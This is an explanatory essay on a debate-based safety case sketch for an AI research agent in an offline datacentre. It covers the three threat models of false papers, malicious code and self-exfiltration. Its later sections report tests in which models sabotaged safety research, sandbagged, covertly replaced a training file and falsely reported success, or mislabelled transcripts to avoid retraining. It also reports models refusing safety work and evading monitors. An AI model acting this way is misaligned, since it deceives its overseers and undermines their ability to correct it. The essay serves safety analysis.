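# Research sabotage, malicious code and self-exfiltration: threat models for an AI research agent in an offline datacentre

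## The research agent, the offline datacentre and the safety case

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research on its own. A developer gives it a question, and it writes code, runs experiments, reads the results, decides what to try next and writes up what it found. Such an agent is useful to AI companies because much of their work on making models better and safe consists of these tasks. But an agent that does one or two weeks of human work in half a day produces more than its developers can check line by line, and if its goals differ from theirs, it pursues its own goals from inside the company that is building the next generation of models.

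One response to this problem is to run the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, let it act freely there, and take out only a research paper. In May 2025, four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined this approach in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). The paper asks what a developer would have to show before running such an agent. As part of its answer, it lists the harms that could still occur: false papers, malicious code that leaves with the results, and the escape of the agent itself.

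### What happens in a run

The developers first choose a conceptual or empirical question about AI research and development. The question must take a person in 2025 roughly five to fifteen days to answer, and it must not depend on value judgements. One example is how a program that operates a computer should store context for reuse. Another is how to train a model built from many specialised parts so that switching off one part removes one body of knowledge.

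The developers send a question into the datacentre, and the agent can use the machines there in any way it finds useful for a fixed period, which Buhl and colleagues suggest should be 12 hours. At the end the agent sends back something like a research paper. As a safety measure, the developers then reset the datacentre before sending the next question. Nothing the agent left on the machines survives the reset, so an agent working towards a harmful end over many runs would have to start afresh each time.

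Before starting this work, the agent is trained with a method called debate. Two copies of the model argue over whether an answer is right, a judge (a human, or a model that imitates human judgement) picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The hope is that lying loses, because the opponent gains by exposing the lie. This training continues during the run, with debates over every action the agent takes and regular updates to the model.

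A second copy of the model, which Buhl and colleagues call the oracle, works outside the datacentre and advises the staff. It helps them brainstorm, set priorities and design research, but it cannot run code, and the developers log and monitor its conversations. The oracle might persuade researchers to give it more access, blackmail them or give them misleading advice. Even a harmless oracle could make staff worse at their jobs if they rely on it too much. The oracle therefore needs its own safety argument, and so does the combination of the two copies, because they might coordinate covertly. The proposal includes placeholders for both arguments but develops only the argument for the agent in the datacentre.

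### Claims, side-claims and defeaters

That argument takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and the safety of high-rise buildings. They belong to a style of regulation that sets goals rather than fixed rules and leaves the developer to argue that a particular system meets them.

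A family going away for a week could make a simple safety case for their house. Their *claim* is that the house will come to no serious harm while they are away. They break it down into smaller claims: the cooker is off, the water is off at the mains, and the doors are locked. Their *evidence* for each is that somebody checked. *Arguments* connect the evidence and the claims. The family needs one argument for why a dial at zero is a good enough reason to believe that the cooker is off, and another for why the smaller claims together establish the main one.

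That last explanation has a gap. The cooker, the water and the doors could all be in order and the house could still burn down because of an iron upstairs. The family is also relying on the claim that nothing else in the house could do serious damage. Safety engineers call this a *side-claim*, a claim that justifies a step in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the general rule that whenever an argument runs through a list, whether of components or of hazards, it needs evidence that the list is complete. Without it, the smaller claims may strongly support the large one, but they do not imply it.

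A *defeater* is any factor, condition or event that would weaken or invalidate a safety claim (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, *Defeater Cards*, 2026). Some defeaters undermine the evidence, such as a loose cooker dial that reads zero even when the ring is on. Others contradict the claim directly, such as a neighbour's call to report smoke. The iron is a defeater of the side-claim, and in practice this kind is the hardest to find, because even a careful check of the cooker won't reveal it. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards, because people who build a case for a system tend to read the evidence in its favour.

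Buhl and colleagues wrote a sketch of a safety case, which lays out the argument in detail while much of the evidence is still missing. AISI announced a programme of such sketches in 2024. It held that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more capable than those of the day, and that a detailed guess is easier to check for holes than a high-level argument. A sketch also works as a research plan. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published a few weeks before the proposal, its co-author Pfau (2025) described breaking a broad safety claim into assumptions until each one is a problem that several groups can work on in parallel.

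Some safety engineers dislike how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas an established safety case covers a system from the first design decisions until its retirement. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of how engineers designed it, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the argument. This criticism applies less to this sketch than to many others, since half of the sketch's main claims concern the agent's training. It does apply to the part about the datacentre, which starts from the finished agent and covers the harm it could do.

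### The four key claims

The developer's overall goal is to show that the agent is honest enough not to cause an unacceptable outcome, where "honest" has the narrow meaning of giving correct answers. Buhl and colleagues rest this on four key claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game, so that neither side could gain much by playing differently.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
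3. While the agent is at work, that fraction will not drift above a fixed limit, written ε, because training continues.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

If the first three claims hold, the developer knows how often the agent goes wrong, but not how much damage it does when it goes wrong. The fourth claim has to address that damage, and it rests on the three threat models. To defend it, a developer would have to rule out research sabotage, malicious code attacks and self-exfiltration, and would also need a side-claim that these are all the relevant ways for things to fail. Buhl and colleagues support this side-claim with expert input and threat modelling, which means finding and describing the routes to harm. They then pursue only research sabotage in any detail.

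The fourth claim rests on an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. If ρ is the most damage any single decision can do, and k is the number of decisions made before the next round of training, then the setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. A bad habit can do roughly ρk of damage before training can correct it.

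An offline datacentre should count as low-stakes because the agent can affect the outside world only through what leaves the building. Continued training also removes the kinds of misbehaviour that debate catches, and the resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate. The questions come from a field in which Buhl and colleagues expect human judges to have fewer systematic biases than elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent is not *extremely* superhuman, a condition that does not depend on how well the datacentre is built.

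What should count as a single "action" in the datacentre affects all of this, and Buhl and colleagues list it as an open question. An error rate of one in a thousand means something quite different if an action is a line of code than if it is a whole experiment.

### Why the argument assumes the worst

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals at odds with those its developers intended. This could happen because the developers rewarded the wrong thing in training. It could also happen when they rewarded the right thing, if the system learned a different goal that matched the reward in training but doesn't match it elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how likely either is to produce a dangerous system, and Buhl and colleagues take no side. They ask how a developer could argue robustly that a particular system is not misaligned, given that it might be.

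By the argument's fourth claim, a small share of errors remains. These are the errors the judges failed to catch, so they are not a random sample. Nobody has a good way to tell where the judges' blind spots are or what mistakes there would lead to. A scheming agent, one that covertly works towards a goal of its own, would put its harmful actions in exactly those places and could combine them into a single plan. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat every remaining error as having the worst possible result. The forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses the blunter wording "as if the system is a maximally competent schemer".

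The worst-case assumption is that the agent is as bad as it can be within the error rate that training has secured, so the fourth claim is only as good as the three before it. Buhl and colleagues also mention a milder assumption, that the judges catch the most severe errors and miss only minor ones. That may well be true, but a developer would need evidence for it, which the worst-case assumption does not require. Under the worst-case assumption, the developer can ignore the agent's motives and assess only what an agent in that datacentre is able to do. However, a benign agent could then fail the test because of harms it would never have caused.

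The assumption also covers ordinary mistakes and dishonesty, which are easier to observe than scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by three of the four original researchers, cites tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Neither figure is evidence of a hidden plan. An argument built to withstand a schemer would also cover such errors as long as the limit on the error rate holds, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the limit would hold. They argue that human judgement is systematically wrong on many alignment research tasks, and that debate in its current form may not work because it offers no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same flaws.

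### How far the proposal is from practice

The setting is hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques. The most visible gap is in the first key claim. The sketch needs a guarantee against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knew how to give one. One commenter on the forum version objected that such a guarantee is nearly as hard to get as alignment itself, since it amounts to making the model reveal any knowledge that people could verify.

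Another commenter criticised the datacentre set-up, expecting the AI systems to subvert it, for instance by convincing a human to let them out. Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, agreed that the fourth key claim is the weakest part of the sketch. She wrote that the sketch had not put enough emphasis on the possibility that the rules of the deployment would not hold, whether because of persuasion or because the agent interferes with its own continued training. This part, which includes the three threat models, is the least developed in the proposal. The team spent less time on it, as a stop-gap, because it hoped to move on to settings where the stakes are higher.

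Research agents now exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that take one known fault in a model, such as deception or flattery, and look for a training method that reduces it. The agents' best methods beat the one-shot ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

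AI agents in 2026 commonly work with far more access than the isolated agent in the proposal. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online, which an agent without a connection cannot do. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) relayed a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs often run models internally without safeguards. An agent with no connection, a single intended output and a reset after every run is an easy case by comparison, and the less restricted agents could also do any harm that it could still do.

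## How the unacceptable outcomes divide into three

Buhl and colleagues explain their choice of threat models in three sentences. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent affects the outside world only through what leaves the datacentre.
2. Whatever leaves is either an output or the agent itself.
3. Every output is either legitimate or illegitimate.
4. A legitimate output does harm only by being a false paper.
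5. An illegitimate output does harm only by being malicious code.

The result is a small tree:

```
Harm to the outside world
├── through an output
│   ├── legitimate ........ false papers (research sabotage)
│   └── illegitimate ...... malicious code attack
└── through the agent ..... self-exfiltration
```

"Legitimate" here means that what leaves the datacentre is the type of thing the developers asked for. They asked for a paper, so a paper full of invented data is still a legitimate output, but a virus in the same file is not.

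### Outcomes, routes, failure modes and threat models

Suppose the agent tests a method for training models not to deceive people, and the method only makes the trained model better at hiding its deception. The agent invents data showing that the method works, the checks miss the fabrication, and the company uses the method on its next model. That model deceives its users, with disastrous results.

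- The *unacceptable outcome* is the disaster.
- The *route* is the paper, which carried the agent's influence out of the building.
- The *failure mode* is the particular way things went wrong: invented data got past the checks.
- The *threat model* is the whole account, in which a misaligned agent uses invented results in a paper to make the company train a deceptive model.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides this a little differently, using a threat actor, a harm vector and a target to build what it calls a risk model. In one of its examples, an AI system helps a person without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The harm vector is close to what this example calls a route. Feakins and colleagues think the nearest term in traditional safety engineering is "hazardous event", an event that can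 cause harm. Safety engineers distinguish this from risk, which combines a harm's probability with its severity, neither of which a threat model gives on its own.

People use the term "threat model" loosely, even within AI safety. The examples of threat models in *Safety Cases* (2024) include a model's weights leaving the server and AI systems developing weapons of mass destruction. The first is a route to an outcome, and the second is much closer to an outcome itself.

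The three-way division is similarly loose. It sorts the routes by which the agent's influence gets out, although Buhl and colleagues describe it as breaking down the unacceptable outcomes. The same outcome, the deceptive model in the example, could come about by any of the three routes. A false paper could recommend the wrong training method, malicious code could tamper with the training data, or an escaped copy of the agent could break into the company's computers and tamper with the data directly.

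### Why sort by route

Most lists of AI risks sort by who or what is responsible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse by people, misalignment of the AI system, and systemic effects that no single actor intended. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into one category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys earlier schemes. Some have separate headings for AI races and for failings inside organisations, and one sorts by accountability, with types such as wilful indifference and criminal weaponisation.

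*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest to dividing risks by motive. If the user is the adversary, the risk is misuse, and if the AI is the adversary, it is misalignment. The other two areas are mistakes and structural risks. The paper describes the four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment. If outcomes are sorted by route, this case is self-exfiltration because the weights got out, regardless of who helped or why.

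Sorting the outcomes by motive would also require knowing what the agent wants, which the worst-case assumption lets a developer leave open. An invented result and an honest error both leave the datacentre in the paper, and the same check has to catch both.

Sorting the outcomes by victim would work even worse. One false paper could hurt the company, the users of its next model and people who have never used its models. It would appear under all three headings, and every further consequence would add to the list. The route by which the paper leaves the datacentre comes before any of these harms.

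The biggest advantage of listing an agent's routes to the outside world, rather than its possible motives, is completeness. Engineers can inspect a building for ways out, but nobody can list every motive an AI system might have. This only works because the datacentre is closed. An agent with an internet connection can reach the world in so many ways that listing them all would be about as hopeless as listing its motives.

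Dividing the outcomes by route discards useful information about their causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. A developer who treats all false papers alike cannot use that difference to decide where to direct effort.

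### What kind of statement each premise is

The premise that the agent affects the world only through what leaves the datacentre is an engineering claim, and whether it is true depends on the datacentre. A forgotten network cable would be enough to make it false. Buhl and colleagues assume sufficient security without arguing for it. *Safety Cases* sets out a procedure in which developers first specify the unacceptable outcomes and then justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that human thieves cannot get at the weights. Isolation would fit naturally among those assumptions, supported by its own evidence.

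The datacentre argument relies on isolation both to help prevent the agent's escape and to justify listing only three unacceptable outcomes. If isolation fails, the developer loses some protection against escape and the grounds for believing that escape, papers and code are the only concerns. Elsewhere in the sketch, Buhl and colleagues describe the agent's means of influence a little more broadly, as exported information or "actions within an offline datacentre", which allows for harm that occurs entirely inside the datacentre.

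The split between legitimate and illegitimate outputs, by contrast, is true by definition, since whatever is not legitimate is illegitimate. No discovery about the datacentre could refute it, so it gives a developer no information about what might come out. A developer also can't use it to classify a particular harm without first defining "legitimate". Buhl and colleagues count bugged code in the final paper as research sabotage, so harmful code alone does not make an outcome a malicious code attack.

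The premise that whatever leaves the datacentre is "an output or the agent itself" is not true by definition. An output is anything the developers carry out, and the agent itself normally means a copy of its weights. In principle, something that is neither could leave, such as a signal or a small program that gets out on its own. The premise is exhaustive only if "the agent itself" covers everything that gets out without the developers carrying it, which stretches the phrase well beyond its normal meaning.

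The two halves also overlap, because a copy of the weights hidden among the results is both an output and the agent. The overlap doesn't invalidate the argument, since it only means a developer rules out the same event twice.

The last two premises each replace a broad category with a narrower label. Harmful legitimate outputs become "false papers", although Buhl and colleagues also worry about papers that mislead without saying anything technically false. Harmful illegitimate outputs become "malicious code", although an illegitimate output could be anything the developers did not ask for. Both labels may be good approximations, but that needs to be checked empirically.

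### When the parts imply the whole

Buhl and colleagues call a breakdown *deductive* if the smaller claims logically imply the larger one. A breakdown that is not deductive also needs a side-claim. They do not treat the step to the three threat models as deductive.

Goemans and colleagues, whose group includes three of the four people behind the datacentre sketch, use both types of breakdown in an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They first divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. "Novel" means "not conventional", so this division is complete by definition, and they offer no evidence for its completeness. They then divide the conventional attacks into a list of specific risk models. This list could easily miss something, so they ask for evidence that it is complete, such as risk modelling by authoritative outsiders. They add that the outsiders may also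 miss things, because governments keep some attack methods secret.

The list is complete by definition because its leftover category, novel attacks, includes every attack that nobody has thought of yet. A developer cannot test a model on those attacks, so the doubt about what the list might have missed remains within that category. Goemans and colleagues rely instead on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that this supports the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough.

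The datacentre argument could likewise have stopped at three broad categories: legitimate outputs, illegitimate outputs and anything that gets out by other means. Given isolation, these would cover every outcome. But the developer would then have to show that no illegitimate output of any kind could do serious damage, and it is hard to see where they would start. Security teams do know how to look for malicious code. Narrower labels make the three threat models easier to investigate, though it becomes harder to defend the claim that they cover every unacceptable outcome. I think most developers would accept that tradeoff.

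### What the completeness claim has to cover

The logic fits on one line. Let U stand for an unacceptable outcome, and let S, M and E stand for research sabotage, a malicious code attack and self-exfiltration. The completeness claim is then

U → (S ∨ M ∨ E)

or in words, if an unacceptable outcome happens, it happens through at least one of the three. A developer who also shows that S, M and E will not happen can conclude that U will not happen either.

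Buhl and colleagues word the claim as having identified all relevant failure modes. "Relevant" restricts it to failures that could lead to an unacceptable outcome, so an overlooked nuisance would not refute it. If the datacentre is isolated, the claim has to establish three things:

- nothing capable of such harm gets out except outputs and the agent;
- every paper capable of such harm is a false paper;
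- every other output capable of such harm is malicious code.

The split between legitimate and illegitimate outputs cannot be false, so it adds nothing to what the completeness claim has to prove. The claim also doesn't have to show that the three threats can be prevented, because a separate argument for each threat covers that.

Even a complete list may not be enough, because the argument can also depend on how the items fit together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a developer claims it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this, covering incident monitoring, safety case revision and emergency shutdown. All three could be true and the developer could still miss the deadline, because days might pass between one activity and the next. The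 argument needs a side-claim that each activity follows the last without delay.

Bloomfield and Rushby set two conditions on any argument that runs through a list. The list must be complete, and the claim must "distribute" over it, meaning that safety from each item separately must add up to safety overall. Hazards often fail the second condition. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) points out that an argument about two hazards needs at least three parts, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. By the same count, three threat models give seven cases: each alone, the three pairs, and all three at once.

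The combinations matter in the datacentre because the sketch's argument is only that *effective* sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can manage in one run. A slightly false paper could still get out, and so could a minor piece of malicious code if the developer defended against malicious code in the same way. Neither would be a disaster alone, but together they might be if the paper's false advice led staff to run the code on a more sensitive machine.

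The one-line formula covers the combination if S means that any false paper gets out, but the sketch does not show that this will not happen. The sketch tries to show that false papers will not cause an unacceptable outcome by themselves. If S means such an outcome, the formula no longer covers the combination, and a developer would have to include combinations in the completeness claim or argue about them separately. Goemans and colleagues include a similar requirement that their breakdown of overall risk cover all the major domains and that the acceptable risks in those domains not add up to an unacceptable one. Buhl and colleagues make a claim of this sort for the agent and the oracle together, but not for the three threat models.

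Doubt about a side-claim also limits confidence in everything above it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate this for a case in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. An assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the developer has dealt with each part, and 99% confident in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete. Overall confidence is

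(0.90 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10) × 0.99 ≈ 0.896

or about 90%. With only 70% confidence in the side-claim, the total would drop to about 63%, and even perfect work on the listed hazards could not raise it above 70%. Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. The inputs are personal judgements, and nobody has estimated them for the datacentre. Still, the multiplication shows why a developer cannot make up for a doubtful list by working harder on the items already on it.

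Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim to an unfinished argument that reads "something missing here", with no evidence behind it, as a constant reminder of the gap. The completeness claim in the sketch is more specific, and Buhl and colleagues name the evidence that should support it. But they have not yet supplied the threat modelling, so for now the claim mostly serves as a similar reminder.

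## Research sabotage through false papers

Suppose a company wants to know whether a monitor, a program that reads an AI system's work and flags signs of deception, is good enough to use on its next model. It sends the question to the agent in the datacentre. Twelve hours later, the agent sends back a paper reporting that the monitor catches 98% of deceptive behaviour, when the true figure is 60%.

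Research sabotage means causing harm through the research itself, which for this agent mostly means writing false papers. But a false paper doesn't prove sabotage. For example, a paper may overstate how well a monitor works because the agent tested it on examples from the monitor's own training data. This could be an honest error. If the agent did it on purpose, only to get a high score from whoever grades the paper, it is cheating. It is sabotage if the agent wanted the company to rely on a weak monitor.

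An agent could also produce a false paper by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Told to build the best monitor it can, it might build a mediocre one, measure it correctly and report that 60% is the best achievable result. The measurement is right, but the paper is false because it presents a half-hearted attempt as a full one. If the agent held back to keep the company from getting a good monitor, the sandbagging is also sabotage.

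A model can cheat in elaborate ways without having any wider plan. In July 2026, UK AISI described a model that ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, after a configuration mistake had made its cybersecurity test impossible to pass. But a model that cheats also has a reason to damage research that would expose it. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model worked on the code of a safety research project. In 12% of cases, it tried to sabotage the code in ways that would have made such cheating harder to detect.

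A developer who reads only the finished paper usually can't tell these explanations apart. Under the worst-case assumption, the developer doesn't need to, because any false paper that passes the checks counts against the agent. The distinction matters more to people who test models for sabotage, since they have to decide whether bad work was deliberate.

### How the agent could falsify a paper

Buhl and colleagues list faked experimental data, misleading experimental set-ups, false claims and buggy code as forms of sabotage in the final paper. In the monitor example, the agent could invent the 98%. It could test the monitor only on clumsy lies and get a real 98%. It could measure 60% and write in the summary that the monitor is reliable. Or it could attach a faulty scoring program to the paper, so that staff who test the monitor themselves also get 98%.

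Different kinds of false paper call for different checks. Rerunning the experiment exposes invented data but not a misleading set-up, which gives the same answer every time. To catch that, a reader has to ask what the experiment should have tested. A reader can spot an overconfident summary by comparing it with the results. A faulty scoring program is worse because it corrupts the check itself. It still counts as research sabotage because it does its damage by giving staff wrong results, whereas code that attacks the computers it runs on belongs to the malicious code threat model.

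### How a false result does harm later

The harm comes some time after the paper leaves the datacentre. The company installs the monitor and, because staff trust it, gives the next model more freedom and reviews less of its work by hand. Staff believe the monitor misses 2% of the model's deceptions, but it misses 40%.

UK AISI gave other examples in November 2025: a model doing research could weaken safety guardrails, introduce subtle bugs into oversight tools or poison the training data of future models. In its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also considers a model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so raises the risk of serious harm later. Anthropic gives the example of a model that alters the results of safety research.

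A paper can do just as much damage by wrongly reporting that a good method fails. The company drops the method and may never have an incident that prompts anyone to recheck the paper.

False papers are a threat only if developers act on what agents write, and developers have growing reasons to do so. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Claude Opus 4.8 agents found methods that reduced ten common faults, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had worked on. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers did not improve their results. As honest agents perform better, staff are likely to check agents' work less closely, including work from a dishonest agent.

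### Simulated research assistants

Most of the evidence on whether current models would do this comes from simulations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was given a task such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. Another model played the human user and made up the tool outputs. In every task, the assistant could do poor work that would leave the model under study closer to the assistant's own preferences.

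The main results cover five sets of scenarios:

- safety research on the assistant itself, such as training it to care less about its own preservation;
- the same safety research on a different model;
- ordinary research on the assistant itself, such as improving its mathematics;
- the same ordinary research, but without telling the simulating model to hunt for misbehaviour;
- ordinary research on a different model, again without the hunt for misbehaviour.

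Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in any of them. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed some of these by hand and found only false alarms. In most of the reviewed cases, the assistant had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it.

In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. The research topic affected refusals far more than whether the assistant was itself the model under study. In some refusals, the assistant objected that a model's self-preservation or willingness to blow the whistle was worth keeping. In others, it said that a model should not help to train itself, or that changes this broad needed human approval. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format some scenario descriptions for the study, saying it did not want to help with research on deception or harmful capabilities.

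A refusal is not sabotage, because the staff know that the work has not been done. Still, it suggests that models object to particular kinds of safety research, and such an objection could motivate a less candid model to sabotage the work.

The biggest reason for caution is that the models sometimes flagged the scenario as a possible test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, and for Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Souly and colleagues' simulated coding environment was realistic enough that no model could reliably tell it from real use on ordinary tasks. The models were much better at telling the difference on the sabotage scenarios, largely because the tasks were so sensitive. Souly and colleagues point out that a real assignment of this kind would look just as sensitive, so a model might flag it as a test too.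 That reduces the concern somewhat, but a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection would have passed all of these tests.

### Carrying on with sabotage

By April 2026 UK AISI had expanded the tests to 297 scenarios. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again the testers found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models almost never refused to help. If each scenario ran once for each model, a model with no cases in 297 could still sabotage up to about 1% of such tasks, even assuming that it did not change its behaviour because it suspected a test. However, all the models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

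A new type of test gave less reassuring results. The testers used a separate model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and presented this to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could then report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

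In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview did carry on, it reasoned privately about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in its visible output. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, this happened in 5–8% of cases. UK AISI doesn't know why the difference is so large.

The 7% may overstate the risk, since a model that never starts sabotaging would not normally be halfway through an attempt. But a research agent works for hours on files that it, or another copy of it, wrote earlier. If one bad action makes the next more likely, bad actions will come in clusters, which matters a great deal for the argument about the datacentre.

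### Covert changes and false labels

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage and found it. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they wrote scenarios, ran them on models from several companies and kept adjusting them in search of bad behaviour. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. The team plans a training step that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini has objected, the project lead has overruled it, and the training run is waiting to start.

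In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Gemini replaced a file so that the training step would have no effect. The run finished normally, and Gemini posted a summary that reported success and left out the change. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 attempts at this scenario, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one covert change in 20 attempts. The other ten models made no covert changes in 200 attempts, but many of them interfered openly. Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the run without permission in 13 of 20 attempts and told the team each time.

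Gemini voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 attempts, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the run in 7 of those 12 attempts and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to tell whether suspicion made any difference. The rates are also a poor basis for comparing models, since Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. The case does establish that a widely available model will, under some conditions, falsify safety research and hide it.

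In their other experiment on research integrity, a judge model read a transcript in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping to maintain a surveillance system. The judge only had to classify whether the model had complied, and the right answer was always no. But the judge also learned that the company would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train future models out of such behaviour. Mythos Preview then gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

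To check that the consequence caused the errors, Lynch and colleagues reversed it, so that a wrong answer would now discourage the refusals. Error rates fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8, although the transcripts and the right answer were the same. A stricter definition of compliance also lowered the Claude judges' error rates, to between 6.7% and 23.3%, and several of them then often declined to answer. Models from other companies erred in 1.1–14.4% of cases under the original conditions, but the transcripts all involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

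This matters for the datacentre because debate training relies on a model that imitates human judges. Buhl and colleagues recognise that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, and they suggest ruling this out with tests that show it lacks the ability to do so. A judge model that distorts its answers to protect behaviour it values would make mistakes on the same topics where the agent has a reason to lie. The error rate ε would then be too optimistic for those topics.

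### Can developers catch it?

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the team had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

Concealed sabotage is harder to detect. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could sandbag on evaluations undetected when pushed to evade monitoring. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The AI news publication Transformer quoted OpenAI's conclusion about covert sandbagging, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told Transformer he is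 "very worried" that the model already underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like. OpenAI's tests show only that the model can underperform undetected when pushed.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors also struggle to tell staged sabotage from honest research.

### Low-stakes settings

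If nobody can guarantee that an agent will never sabotage its research, a developer can still try to ensure that a little sabotage does no serious harm. Christiano's low-stakes condition is meant to achieve this. It requires that ρk, the most damage one decision can do times the number of decisions between rounds of training, be small relative to everything at stake.

With a perfect training objective, an agent that keeps learning on the job should then end up within

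O(ρk√T)

of the total value that an aligned agent would achieve over T decisions. The O means "up to a constant factor". Because the shortfall grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as many decisions cost only ten times as much, and the average loss per decision shrinks. The agent makes mistakes in new situations, training corrects them, and they stop adding up. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simpler kinds of learning. For large neural networks the limit is a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem.

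The agent in the datacentre doesn't have a perfect training objective, because its judges miss some errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore give a version of the limit with an extra term:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the fraction of mistakes that remain even when training has gone as well as it can. The extra term grows in proportion to T, the number of decisions. Continued training can't remove these mistakes because the judges never notice them, so the developer has to keep them rare or keep ρ low.

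ρ is hard to keep low in research because it has to include everything that follows from a decision. A developer can correct the agent the day after it writes a false paper, but this does not withdraw the paper or repair a model that the company has trained by following the paper's advice. Whether the datacentre is low-stakes therefore depends partly on how quickly and how heavily the company relies on the research produced there.

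### The argument from Z bad actions

For the main safety case, Buhl and colleagues use a simpler version that counts actions instead of adding up losses. They let Z be the smallest number of individually bad actions that could bring about an unacceptable outcome. The argument against research sabotage then has two steps:

1. Effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions.
2. An agent with error rate ε is very unlikely to take that many bad actions in a single run.

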